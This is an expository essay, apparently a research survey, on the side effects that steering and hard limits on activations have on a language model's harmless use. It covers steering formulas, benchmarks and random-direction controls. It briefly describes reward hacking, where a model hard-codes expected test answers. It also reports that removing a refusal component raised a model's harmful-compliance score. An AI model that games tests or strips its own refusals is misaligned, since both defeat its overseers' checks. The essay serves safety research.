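# What Hard Limits on a Language Model's Internal Activations Cost in Ordinary Use

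## Activations, directions and the cost to ordinary use

Activation editing methods change how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The intermediate numbers are its activations. A developer with access to them can alter them between layers, which changes the text the model produces. Safety researchers use such edits to make a model less likely to, for example, help attack a computer network or encourage a distressed user's delusions.

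The simplest edit, soft steering, adds the same vector to every activation. A hard limit instead holds some internal quantity below a cap or above a floor, fixes it at one value, restricts the size of the whole activation, or removes one component of it. Either kind of edit could worsen answers to harmless requests, which are the majority, because it also runs on those requests unless something restricts it. Anthropic tried a cap for this reason, writing that constantly steering models might make them safer but "risks hurting their capabilities". Whether hard limits avoid that risk depends largely on what an activation contains.

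### From text to activations

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and assigns each one a number from a fixed vocabulary ("cat" might become 1777). A lookup table converts that number into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

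The vector keeps the same length of list throughout, 3,072 numbers in the small model Llama 3.2 3B and 8,192 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. (The 3B and 70B count the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, in billions.) More importantly, a layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream, a name that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to this repeated addition. Each token has its own residual stream. An edit at layer 20 changes the sum that every later layer receives, so a single well-placed edit can redirect a whole answer. The edit is also hard to contain, because the later layers that do arithmetic or keep track of grammar receive the same altered vector.

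### Projection and normalisation

A direction is a vector of length one that researchers associate with some behaviour or concept, such as refusing. The projection of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if an activation is h = (2, 6, 3), though a real one has thousands of numbers, and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 6. The part of h that lies along v is 6 × v = (3.6, 4.8, 0), and the remainder, (−1.6, 1.2, 3), is perpendicular to v. Since h has length 7, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 6/7, or about 0.86. Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). Braun treats the projection as a measure of how strongly a feature is present. Moving an activation along a sentiment direction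 should make the text steadily more positive until the effect saturates.

Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, most current models rescale it. The usual method is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper version of an older technique. The older technique subtracted the mean of the entries and then rescaled them; RMSNorm only rescales. It divides every entry by the root mean square of the whole vector,

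RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d),

and then multiplies each entry by a fixed factor learned in training. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, on which much of the research on activation editing relies, all normalise in this way before each attention and feed-forward sublayer. In the example RMS(h) is about 4.04, so the sublayer receives (0.49, 1.48, 0.74), leaving the learned factors aside. Double every entry of h and it receives the same three numbers. Overall length drops out and direction stays.

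This suggests that models store concepts in an activation's direction rather than its length, and there is good evidence for this. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing. Length still matters, because only the copy sent to the sublayer is normalised. The stream itself keeps its length, and the longer it is, the less later layers' additions change it in relative terms. Aparin and Gaintseva found that under strong steering, a modest change in length with the direction held fixed could greatly affect fluency.

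Because of normalisation, an edit can also change the values a sublayer receives for entries the edit left alone. Suppose an edit adds 10 × v to the example, producing (8, 14, 3). The third entry is still 3, because v is zero in that position. But the RMS has risen from 4.04 to 9.47, so the sublayer now receives 0.32 there instead of 0.74. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives this effect for video-generating models, in which one abnormally large entry shrinks all the others after normalisation, and the same arithmetic applies in a language model.

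### How researchers find a direction

The most common way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses a typical version of this method for refusal. It runs 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts through the model, records the activation at the last token of each, and averages each group separately. It then subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one. The contrast can be much broader. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) subtracted the model's average activation when playing a large range of characters (jester, oracle, ghost) from its average when answering as itself. The resulting direction measures the extent to which the model is in its default role as a helpful assistant.

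A difference of means captures whatever differs between the two sets, intended or not. If the harmful prompts are also blunter, or mention chemistry more often, the direction will also reflect bluntness and chemistry.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell the two sets apart. As *EasySteer* (2025) describes it, training looks for a weight vector w whose dot product with an activation predicts which set the activation came from, and w then serves as the direction. Probes are good at separating examples, but they may not find what the model uses. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained one to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that a model had wrongly refused. It scored almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, but they suspected that it was detecting differences in wording between their datasets.

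A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that finds directions without starting from a contrast. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Each position in the list is a feature, and each feature has its own direction in the decoder. Researchers then look at the text on which a feature is active and give the feature a label, such as "medical terminology".

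*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) builds its steering direction from a few SAE features, expecting them to carry less unrelated information than a difference of means. That expectation is reasonable, but the evidence on SAE steering so far is mixed. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, reported that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that those results understated how well SAEs can perform. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, SAE steering came close to a light form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark. How well SAE steering works seems to depend a good deal on who selects the features and how.

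### Why one direction carries several things

Two features can change independently only if their directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, moving the activation along one direction changes its projection onto the other by the distance moved times their cosine similarity. A second concept in the earlier example might have direction w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity with v is 0.48. The projection of h onto w is then 6. Deleting the part of h along v, which is meant to remove only the first concept, also lowers the projection onto w to 3.12.

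A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and models appear to represent many more concepts than that, so some overlap is unavoidable. This arrangement is known as superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with five directions in a plane, which cannot all be at right angles to each other. Crowding alone might not matter much, because a space of thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, which barely interfere with each other.

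The more serious overlap is between concepts with related meanings. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from overlap that only saves space. A model may store marine biology and abstract algebra in the same dimensions because they rarely occur together, so context settles which one is meant. The days of the week share dimensions because they are related, and their arrangement reflects how. A better extraction method will not separate concepts that overlap for this second reason.

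Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured how overlap between directions affects steering. They built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard. They then pushed the activations of single words along one direction while asking the model to rate the word on another. In their example, pushing "piano" towards beautiful makes the model more likely to call it soft. This spillover increased with the cosine similarity between the two directions. If the 32 directions were perpendicular, any three would account for about 9% of their variation, but the leading three accounted for more than 45% in the 3B Llama model and more than 33% in the 70B one. Spillover was much weaker in the larger model, but so was the intended effect, and Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the weaker spillover to a general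 resistance to steering rather than to cleaner separation between directions.

A direction labelled "unsafe" can contain both a tendency to comply with harmful requests and a tendency to refuse them. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) took the difference of means between very unsafe and safe answers and split it into components with a small SAE. Some components were for hacking and explosives, while others were for refusing or for calling the request illegal. This explained why adding the direction, which should have made the models more compliant with harmful requests, left their score on a test of such compliance at or below where it started in three of four settings (two models, two layers each). In an earlier layer of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the refusal component raised the score from 0.057 to 0.352, compared with 0.018 for the unedited model. Removal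 made little difference in the later layers, so the separation was far from complete.

The mixture also varies with the method. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects, found that interventions on refusal consistently altered social behaviours too. Two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination had opposite effects on a different kind. An edit's label is therefore poor evidence of its other effects. A safety edit would probably cause the most trouble in harmless subjects close to harmful ones, such as toxicology, computer security or crime fiction.

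### Three kinds of benign cost

Benign cost, meaning harm to harmless use, takes three forms. The most obvious is loss of capability. For example, a shopkeeper asks for the price of 14 notebooks at €2.35 each with 10% off, and the edited model gets the answer wrong when the unedited model gets it right. Another is loss of calibration, a mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Asked whether a mushroom is edible, the model might be 95% sure of its answer when it gets that sort of answer right only 70% of the time. Its answers may be no worse than before, so a test that only counts correct answers will miss the change.

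Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. Maskey and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a French translation of the sentence "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" and is refused. They also computed one direction for justified refusals and another for mistaken ones, and found a cosine similarity of 0.41 between them in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. By the rule above, an edit that strengthens justified refusals should also strengthen mistaken ones, though to a lesser degree.

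The three can be hard to tell apart from a score alone. A model that declines a maths problem gets the same zero as one that makes an arithmetic mistake, and you have to read the answers to know which happened.

Fine-tuning, the main alternative to activation editing, also has side effects. It means training an existing model further, on chosen examples or on people's preferences between answers, so that its weights change permanently. This is how a raw text predictor becomes an assistant. Lighter versions such as LoRA train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions unwanted shifts in behaviour that fine-tuning can train into the weights, and suggests activation edits as a possible remedy.

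Researchers check for loss of capability with a few standard tests:

- MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor, with up to ten options per question and more need for reasoning.
- GSM8K consists of primary-school maths problems in words, each taking several steps.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.
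- EQ-Bench tests emotional intelligence by asking how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel particular emotions.
- Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten.

Whether a test detects a loss depends on which skills it measures. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that holding a model to its assistant role might weaken its "soft skills", a loss that a maths test would be unlikely to detect.

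## The edits defined, and how far each moves ordinary activations

How far an edit moves the activations of harmless text follows from its formula, so it can be worked out before testing how the edit affects the model's performance. Here h is an activation, v is the unit direction, and p is the projection of h onto v. Since v has length one, adding a multiple of v to h changes p by exactly that multiple and leaves the component of h perpendicular to v unchanged. Most of the edits differ only in the multiple they add.

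| Edit | New activation | New projection | Leaves h exactly as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (soft steering) | h + s·v | p + s | never |
| Cap at τ | h − max(0, p − τ)·v | min(p, τ) | when p ≤ τ |
| Floor at τ | h + max(0, τ − p)·v | max(p, τ) | when p ≥ τ |
| Clamp to c | h + (c − p)·v | c | only if p is already c |
| Projection-out | h − p·v | 0 | only if p is already 0 |
| Projection-out around the benign mean | h − (p − m)·v | m | only if p is already m |
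| Norm cap at R | h × min(1, R/‖h‖) | p × min(1, R/‖h‖) | when ‖h‖ ≤ R |
| Gated addition | h + g·s·v | p + g·s | when g = 0 |

Here s is the strength of the addition (negative to suppress a behaviour), τ is a limit, c is a fixed value, and m is the projection of the average harmless activation. ‖h‖ is the length of h, R is the maximum allowed length, and g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed.

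In the earlier example, h = (2, 6, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so p = 6. A cap at 5 subtracts 1 × v and gives (1.4, 5.2, 3), while a floor at 5 does nothing. A clamp to 5 gives the same result as the cap, but it would also raise a projection of 4 to 5. Projection-out leaves only the part of h perpendicular to v, which is (−1.6, 1.2, 3). A norm cap at 3.5 halves every entry, because h has length 7.

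The formulas for addition, cap and floor come from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026). Meek and colleagues used these edits against reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers.

Both kinds of projection-out are special cases of the clamp. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) replace the part of an activation that lies along a direction with a chosen amount of that direction, and leave the rest unchanged. Setting the amount to zero gives plain projection-out, and setting it to the benign average, m, gives projection-out around the benign mean. Marshall and colleagues prefer a reference point like m to zero because zero has no special meaning for most behaviours. The usual level of a behaviour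 is rarely "none", and typical activations often lie far from the origin.

Lu and colleagues call their edit activation capping, but it is a floor in the terms used here, since it holds the projection onto their Assistant direction at or above τ. A floor at τ along v is the same edit as a cap at −τ along −v. A cap and a floor together confine the projection to a range, as in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026). The same paper gates its additions at random, token by token, although gates more often test the prompt or the activation. It also rescales each steered vector to its original length. A norm cap is milder, since it only shortens vectors longer than R and keeps their direction, where Aparin and Gaintseva found most of the information about concepts.

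A cap, a floor, a norm cap and a closed gate can leave ordinary activations exactly unchanged. Addition always changes them, and a clamp or projection-out almost always does, because a continuous quantity hardly ever equals the chosen constant.

Caps and floors are also the shortest edits that enforce their limits. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) formulates the problem of finding the smallest change to an activation that brings a linear score back up to τ. When the score is a projection onto a unit vector v, the solution is the floor formula, apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability. Any edit that raises the projection from p to τ must move the activation by τ − p along v, and movement in any other direction only adds length.

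### How far harmless activations move

Every edit in the table except the norm cap moves h along v, so the distance moved is the absolute difference between the old and new projections. The average distance depends on how the projections are distributed. We assume that on harmless text they follow a normal distribution with mean m, measured in units that make the standard deviation 1. We summarize the distances with the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which is the square root of the average squared distance across tokens and gives large moves extra weight.

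For addition, every token moves by the size of s, so that is the RMS shift. If a gate opens on a fraction q of harmless tokens, the RMS shift falls to the size of s times √q. For a clamp to c, the mean squared distance is the variance plus the squared gap between m and c:

RMS shift of a clamp = √((m − c)² + 1)

Projection-out has c = 0 and so costs √(m² + 1). Around the benign mean, c = m and the cost is 1.

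For a cap set t standard deviations above the benign mean, only the upper tail counts. Let z be a token's distance from the benign mean in standard deviations, φ the normal density, and Q(t) the share of tokens above t. The mean squared shift is the integral of (z − t)²φ(z) from t upwards. Expanding the square gives three terms: tφ(t) + Q(t) from z², −2tφ(t) from −2tz, and t²Q(t) from t². Adding them up,

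RMS shift of a cap = √((1 + t²)Q(t) − tφ(t))

A floor t standard deviations below the mean gives the same result. Shortening a vector h to length R moves it by ‖h‖ − R, so a norm cap also gives this result, with R as the limit, if the lengths of harmless activations are normally distributed.

Now let harmless projections have mean 0 and harmful ones mean 3, both with standard deviation 1, and set a cap at 2. The cap touches 2.3% of harmless tokens and moves those by 0.37 on average. The RMS shift over all harmless tokens is 0.076. On harmful text it touches 84% of tokens and lowers the mean projection by 1.08. Addition can lower the harmful mean by the same amount only by moving every token by 1.08, harmless ones included, which is about 14 times the cap's RMS shift. (By the plain average, which gives rare large moves no extra weight, the ratio is about 128.)

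| Edit | Harmless tokens moved | RMS shift on harmless text | Fall in harmful mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 2 | 2.3% | 0.076 | 1.08 |
| Addition of −1.29, only where p > 2 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Addition of −1.08 | all | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Cap at the benign mean | 50% | 0.71 | 3.00 |
| Projection-out around the benign mean | all | 1 | 3 |
| Addition of −3 | all | 3 | 3 |
| Projection-out, benign mean 5 from the origin | all | 5.1 | 8 |

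The gated addition changes activations at the same tokens as the cap but moves them more than twice as far by RMS distance. It subtracts the full 1.29 even when a token is barely over the limit, where the cap would subtract almost nothing.

How far projection-out moves harmless activations depends on how far their mean lies from the origin along the removed direction. If the benign mean is 5 standard deviations from the origin, removing the component moves harmless activations by √26, or about 5.1, standard deviations. Nearly all of that comes from shifting the whole harmless population to a place it never normally occupies. Setting the component to its benign mean instead reduces the movement to 1 standard deviation, but still erases all ordinary variation along the direction. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered Ablation* that harmless activations after the last layer lie far from the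 origin, so plain removal alters harmless answers, and that re-anchoring at the benign mean does not always prevent this.

The position of the limit matters nearly as much for a cap. A cap at the benign mean changes half of all harmless tokens, and its RMS shift is 0.71, more than nine times that of a cap at 2. Its advantage over an addition with the same mean effect is about 4 times, down from about 14 for the cap at 2. Lu and colleagues also set their limit, a floor, close to the mean for ordinary Assistant answers. They tried several percentiles of the projections in a large set of role-playing and ordinary answers, and chose the 25th because it gave the best trade-off between harm and capability. If token projections are spread evenly around the mean for ordinary Assistant answers, this floor changes about half of the tokens in ordinary use.

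### From displacement to damage

Meek and colleagues give three reasons why a cap should be safer for capabilities. A small push is less likely to take an activation outside the range the model has learned to handle. If each push has some chance of a side effect, fewer pushes mean fewer side effects. A bounded projection also leaves fewer possible activations whose effects a developer has to understand. These reasons are plausible, but concluding that an edit does less damage because it moves activations less requires several assumptions, none of which is safe.

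The cap's figure of 0.076 assumes a normal distribution and depends entirely on the upper tail, where a normal curve is most likely to be wrong. Under a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance but heavier tails, a cap at 2 changes 3.0% of tokens instead of 2.3%, yet the RMS shift rises to 0.17. Harmless text is also a mixture of subjects. If 5% of it concerns computer security and has a mean projection of 2 rather than 0, the overall RMS shift is again 0.17. An average over all harmless use would largely hide that about four-fifths of the squared shift falls on that 5%, where the cap changes half the tokens.

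The distribution can also change. If harmless projections are one standard deviation higher in a new setting, the cap at 2 changes 16% of tokens, with an RMS shift of 0.27. Meek and colleagues found that activations had a different distribution when they applied directions from coding tasks to written questions, so they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new limits. Addition shifts activations by 1.08 regardless of the harmless distribution, so the shift is larger than the cap's but easier to predict.

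The share of tokens a cap edits can also understate the share of answers it affects. If a cap edits 2.3% of tokens and the edits are independent, a 200-token answer has only about a 1% chance of containing no edited tokens. Edits probably cluster in practice, so more answers than that will contain none. An edit can also affect later tokens that the cap leaves alone, because attention in later layers draws on the edited tokens before them. That route disappears after the last layer, as Dang and Ngo note, and an edit there can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model writes.

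Limiting activations at several layers can change more tokens than limiting them at one. Lu and colleagues saw useful effects only when they applied their floor at several layers, and they settled on 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. With a limit at the benign mean, eight layers would change between half of ordinary tokens, if the same ones fall below the limit every time, and 99.6%, if the layers are independent. Eight additions of s along a shared direction shift the residual stream by 8s, plus whatever the layers do in response. A repeated cap corrects only for how far the layers in between have pushed the activation back past the limit. Caps therefore compound less than additions do, but the total can't be inferred from the single-layer figure of 0.076.

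The assumption I would expect most readers to grant, that later layers respond in proportion to the size of a move, is also wrong.

 

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation step by step from its value for one prompt to its value for an unrelated prompt. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The jumps were sharper in larger models, up to the 7B models they tested. On this account, a shift of 1.08 barely changes the output if a token's activation starts deep inside a stable region, while a shift of 0.37 might change it sharply if the activation starts near the edge. The size of the shift then matters much less than where the activation starts, and two edits that keep it inside the region are equally harmless, however much their sizes differ.

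Sensitivity also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer by a controlled angle, keeping their length fixed, and measured the effect near the end of the model. Small rotations again did little, but by one measure the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. Directions built from contrasting prompts, the kind that safety edits use, were more sensitive than mixtures of two such directions. This difference was small. The typical exponent they fitted was 2.3, where 2 would mean no preference, which implies that an even mixture has to be rotated only about 5% further for the same effect. The 70-fold range is a bigger problem when comparing edits along different directions by length alone.

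Edits that move an activation the same distance can affect performance differently. Removing an SAE feature shifts the activation as far as doubling it does, but in the opposite direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites an experiment by Lindsey in which removal had a significantly larger effect on performance.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) weights distance by direction. It scores a move δ as δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from reference text, so a move of a given length scores higher along directions in which activations are usually large. In Qwen2.5-14B, the score's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for the weighting than it seems, because the data points include the same methods at different strengths,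 and increasing the strength also increases plain distance. A better test compares the accuracy preserved by minimising the weighted score with that preserved by minimising plain distance. Across four models, average accuracy differed by at most a third of a percentage point, and neither approach was consistently better.

Meek and colleagues use the opposite weighting. They measure a move δ as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is here the covariance of the activations, so a move counts as larger along directions in which activations usually vary little. The two measures can rank the same pair of directions in opposite orders, and it is not clear from the evidence which better predicts damage. But for a cap and an addition along the same v, either weighting multiplies both distances by the same constant, so the 14-fold gap remains.

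How close the model was to a different answer may matter more than how far an edit moves its activations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, reworded MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly and tried to predict which rewordings would make it fail. They used three numbers: the margin by which the right option had led, the displacement of the activation, and the gain, meaning how much that displacement grew or shrank over the next few layers. Together these ranked a failure above a non-failure about 95% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 91% in Gemma 4 31B. But in an earlier analysis of Qwen, the margin alone reached 87%, and adding displacement and gain raised that only to 91%. Hu and colleagues also prove that two shifts with the same size and gain can push an answer in opposite directions, and in Qwen they could alter answers by changing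 only the direction of part of the shift. Rewording a question is not a safety edit, but a small displacement from a safety edit will probably also do most of its damage on questions the model was only just getting right.

The remaining weakness is that the comparison matches edits by how far they shift the mean, when a fair one has to match them by measured harm. The cap at 2 and the addition of −1.08 lower the harmful mean equally, but they do not make the model equally harmless. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever the projection exceeds 2.5. The cap then prevents all misbehaviour, while the addition leaves 28% of harmful tokens above that threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, the cap achieves nothing, since 93% of harmful tokens exceed it with or without the cap, while the addition reduces that to 66%. A lower cap would fix this, but it would also change more harmless tokens. Experiments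 by Eshraghi and colleagues suggest the same gap between mean shift and behaviour. Steering a random half of the tokens at unchanged strength halves the average shift, but in Llama 3.1 8B it kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity.

Meek and colleagues tested caps and additions along the same direction. The model solved 72–77% of ordinary coding problems with the caps and 70–77% with the additions, against 75% unedited. The results should be similar if both edits stayed within the range that later layers absorb. But with 60 runs per setting, each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, enough to hide a real difference.

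## Measuring the trade-off, with soft steering as the baseline

Matching two edits by the harm they prevent requires testing each at more than one strength, because a stronger edit usually prevents more harm but also reduces capability more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a score at a single strength doesn't show this trade-off. It is better to test a range of strengths and plot the frontier, the largest behavioural gain available at each level of capability loss. The capability budget is the largest loss the developer is willing to accept.

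Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the frontier strictly. Let G(α) be the gain in the target behaviour at steering strength α, and let L_k(α) be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. A strength fits a budget ε if

L_k(α) ≥ −ε for every benchmark k,

and the frontier at ε is the largest G(α) among the strengths that fit. Using the lower end of the interval puts the burden of proof on the edit, since a small or noisy test counts against it. Suppose three strengths produce gains of 4, 10 and 18 points, with lower ends of −0.6, −2.1 and −6 points on the worst benchmark. The frontier is then 4 at a budget of 1 point, and 10 at a budget of either 3 or 5.

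An edit of zero strength always stays within the budget, so a frontier of zero means that no useful edit does. One method is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every budget. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much loss the developer will accept.

### A frozen test of soft steering

Raj measured this frontier for contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common form of soft steering that adds a difference of means. The four models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases: refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AIs. The gain was the change in the probability of the intended answer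 when the model had to choose between two answers.

Raj ordered the steps to prevent wishful selection. Raj built each vector from one set of examples, then chose the layer by its behavioural effect on a second set, without consulting any capability score. The next step was to choose the strength that gave the largest gain within a loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage). Raj then froze the setting and tested it on new questions. A setting passed only if the interval for its gain lay above zero and its loss on all three benchmarks stayed within the budget. Raj did not replace settings that failed.

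| Budget | Cases with a nonzero setting | Survived the final test | Survival among nonzero settings | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The behavioural gains were almost the same on the new data, averaging 12.4 points compared with 12.5 on the selection data. Capability held up less well. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their gain, but only 9 stayed within the budget. The survival rate also makes that budget look better than it is, because it excludes the 32 cases in which no nonzero strength qualified. Raising the budget from 3 points to 5 added little. Results varied by model, and at 3 points, 12 of 14 settings survived in Qwen2.5 but only 8 of 14 in Mistral.

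Surviving is weak evidence about skills outside the protected suite. Raj ran two more tests on the settings chosen at 3 points. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points. The interval for the GSM8K change included zero in 42 of the 56 cases, but Raj used only 64 questions, too few to detect a 10-point loss reliably in any one case. If steering did not damage maths, one or two of the 56 intervals should have shown a loss by chance, but 14 did. The average is less certain than 56 cases would suggest, because they all share the same 64 questions.

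This is a serious problem for any claim of "no capability loss". A GSM8K answer needs a chain of steps rather than the single correct choice that multiple-choice benchmarks need, and the edit acts on every token of it. A loss too small to see on MMLU could plausibly build up over a long answer.

Steering also had unintended effects in free-form writing. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 4, with no indication of which were steered. Sycophancy moved as intended, from 1.35 when steered down to 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up. Steering refusal down lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering it up also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether it was steered down or up, so a vector that reduced hallucination on two-way choices increased it, if anything,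 in written answers. No human checked the scores, and 24 prompts is a small sample, but the result is hard to dismiss because hallucination matters mainly in written answers.

### Prompting is a baseline too

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They plotted how clearly each answer expressed a requested concept against an average of eleven side effects on language quality, skills, safety and reliability. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing greater side effects.

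In the smaller model, the strongest steering method, which learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token, raised the concept score by 1.31 on a two-point scale, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it also reduced the relevance of answers to the user's instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Methods that learn the intervention by training generally had better trade-offs than those that take a difference of means. When Yang and colleagues tested the same English-trained vectors in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the intended effect mostly carried over, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods.

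*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found a similar result for steering SAE features. Steering lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% in an 8B Llama model and from 87% to 73% in a 70B one, while a simple prompt barely changed it. Neither comparison is conclusive for safety edits, because adding a concept to an answer is a different task from suppressing a dangerous behaviour, and because users can write instructions that override a prompt but not an activation edit. For harmless use, though, a new edit should have to outperform a good prompt as well as a steering vector.

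### Controls for the direction

An edit that turned every answer into gibberish would prevent nearly all harm, and one that damaged answers less severely could be mistaken for a targeted safety gain. The developer therefore needs to know whether the chosen direction matters or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. The usual check is to repeat the edit along random directions, but it is difficult to decide what counts as the same size.

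Matching the length of the added vector is easiest, but models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disturbance itself instead, measured as off-target KL divergence. For one next-token prediction, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the unedited and edited models give to token x, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly. "Off-target" means that the average is over prompts unrelated to the behaviour. For a small added vector c × v, the divergence is roughly ½c²vᵀFv, where the matrix F describes how sharply the output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, and two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in vᵀFv.

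KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions change, not how much harm the change does. Suppose only two words are possible. A shift from 70% and 30% to 48% and 52% has a KL divergence of about 0.10 and changes which word is more likely. A shift from 99% and 1% to 87% and 13% has about the same divergence but doesn't change which word is more likely. For this reason, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between changes in the predictions, the chosen tokens and the final answer. *SteeringSafety* discards any setting whose average KL divergence on harmless instructions exceeds 0.1, but still finds substantial side effects.

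Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions, all scaled to an off-target KL divergence of about 0.1. The random directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average, so about a quarter of the effect was not specific to sycophancy. None of them matched the full effect, so the learned direction did matter.

Label shuffling is a tougher control. The researcher takes the same pairs of contrasting examples, swaps "positive" and "negative" at random within each pair, and builds a direction in the usual way. This is meant to remove the meaning of the labels while keeping the data and the method the same. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, however, a quarter of the shuffled directions still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The swaps cancel most of the average difference, but rescaling then magnifies the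 remainder to full strength. If the pairs differ mainly along one line, the remainder also lies mainly along that line, however many pairs are used. Four of the 320 shuffled directions beat the real vector, all with cosine similarities above 0.8 to it, and that was enough for the vector to fail the threshold set in advance. I think this failure reflects a weakness of the control more than of the vector.

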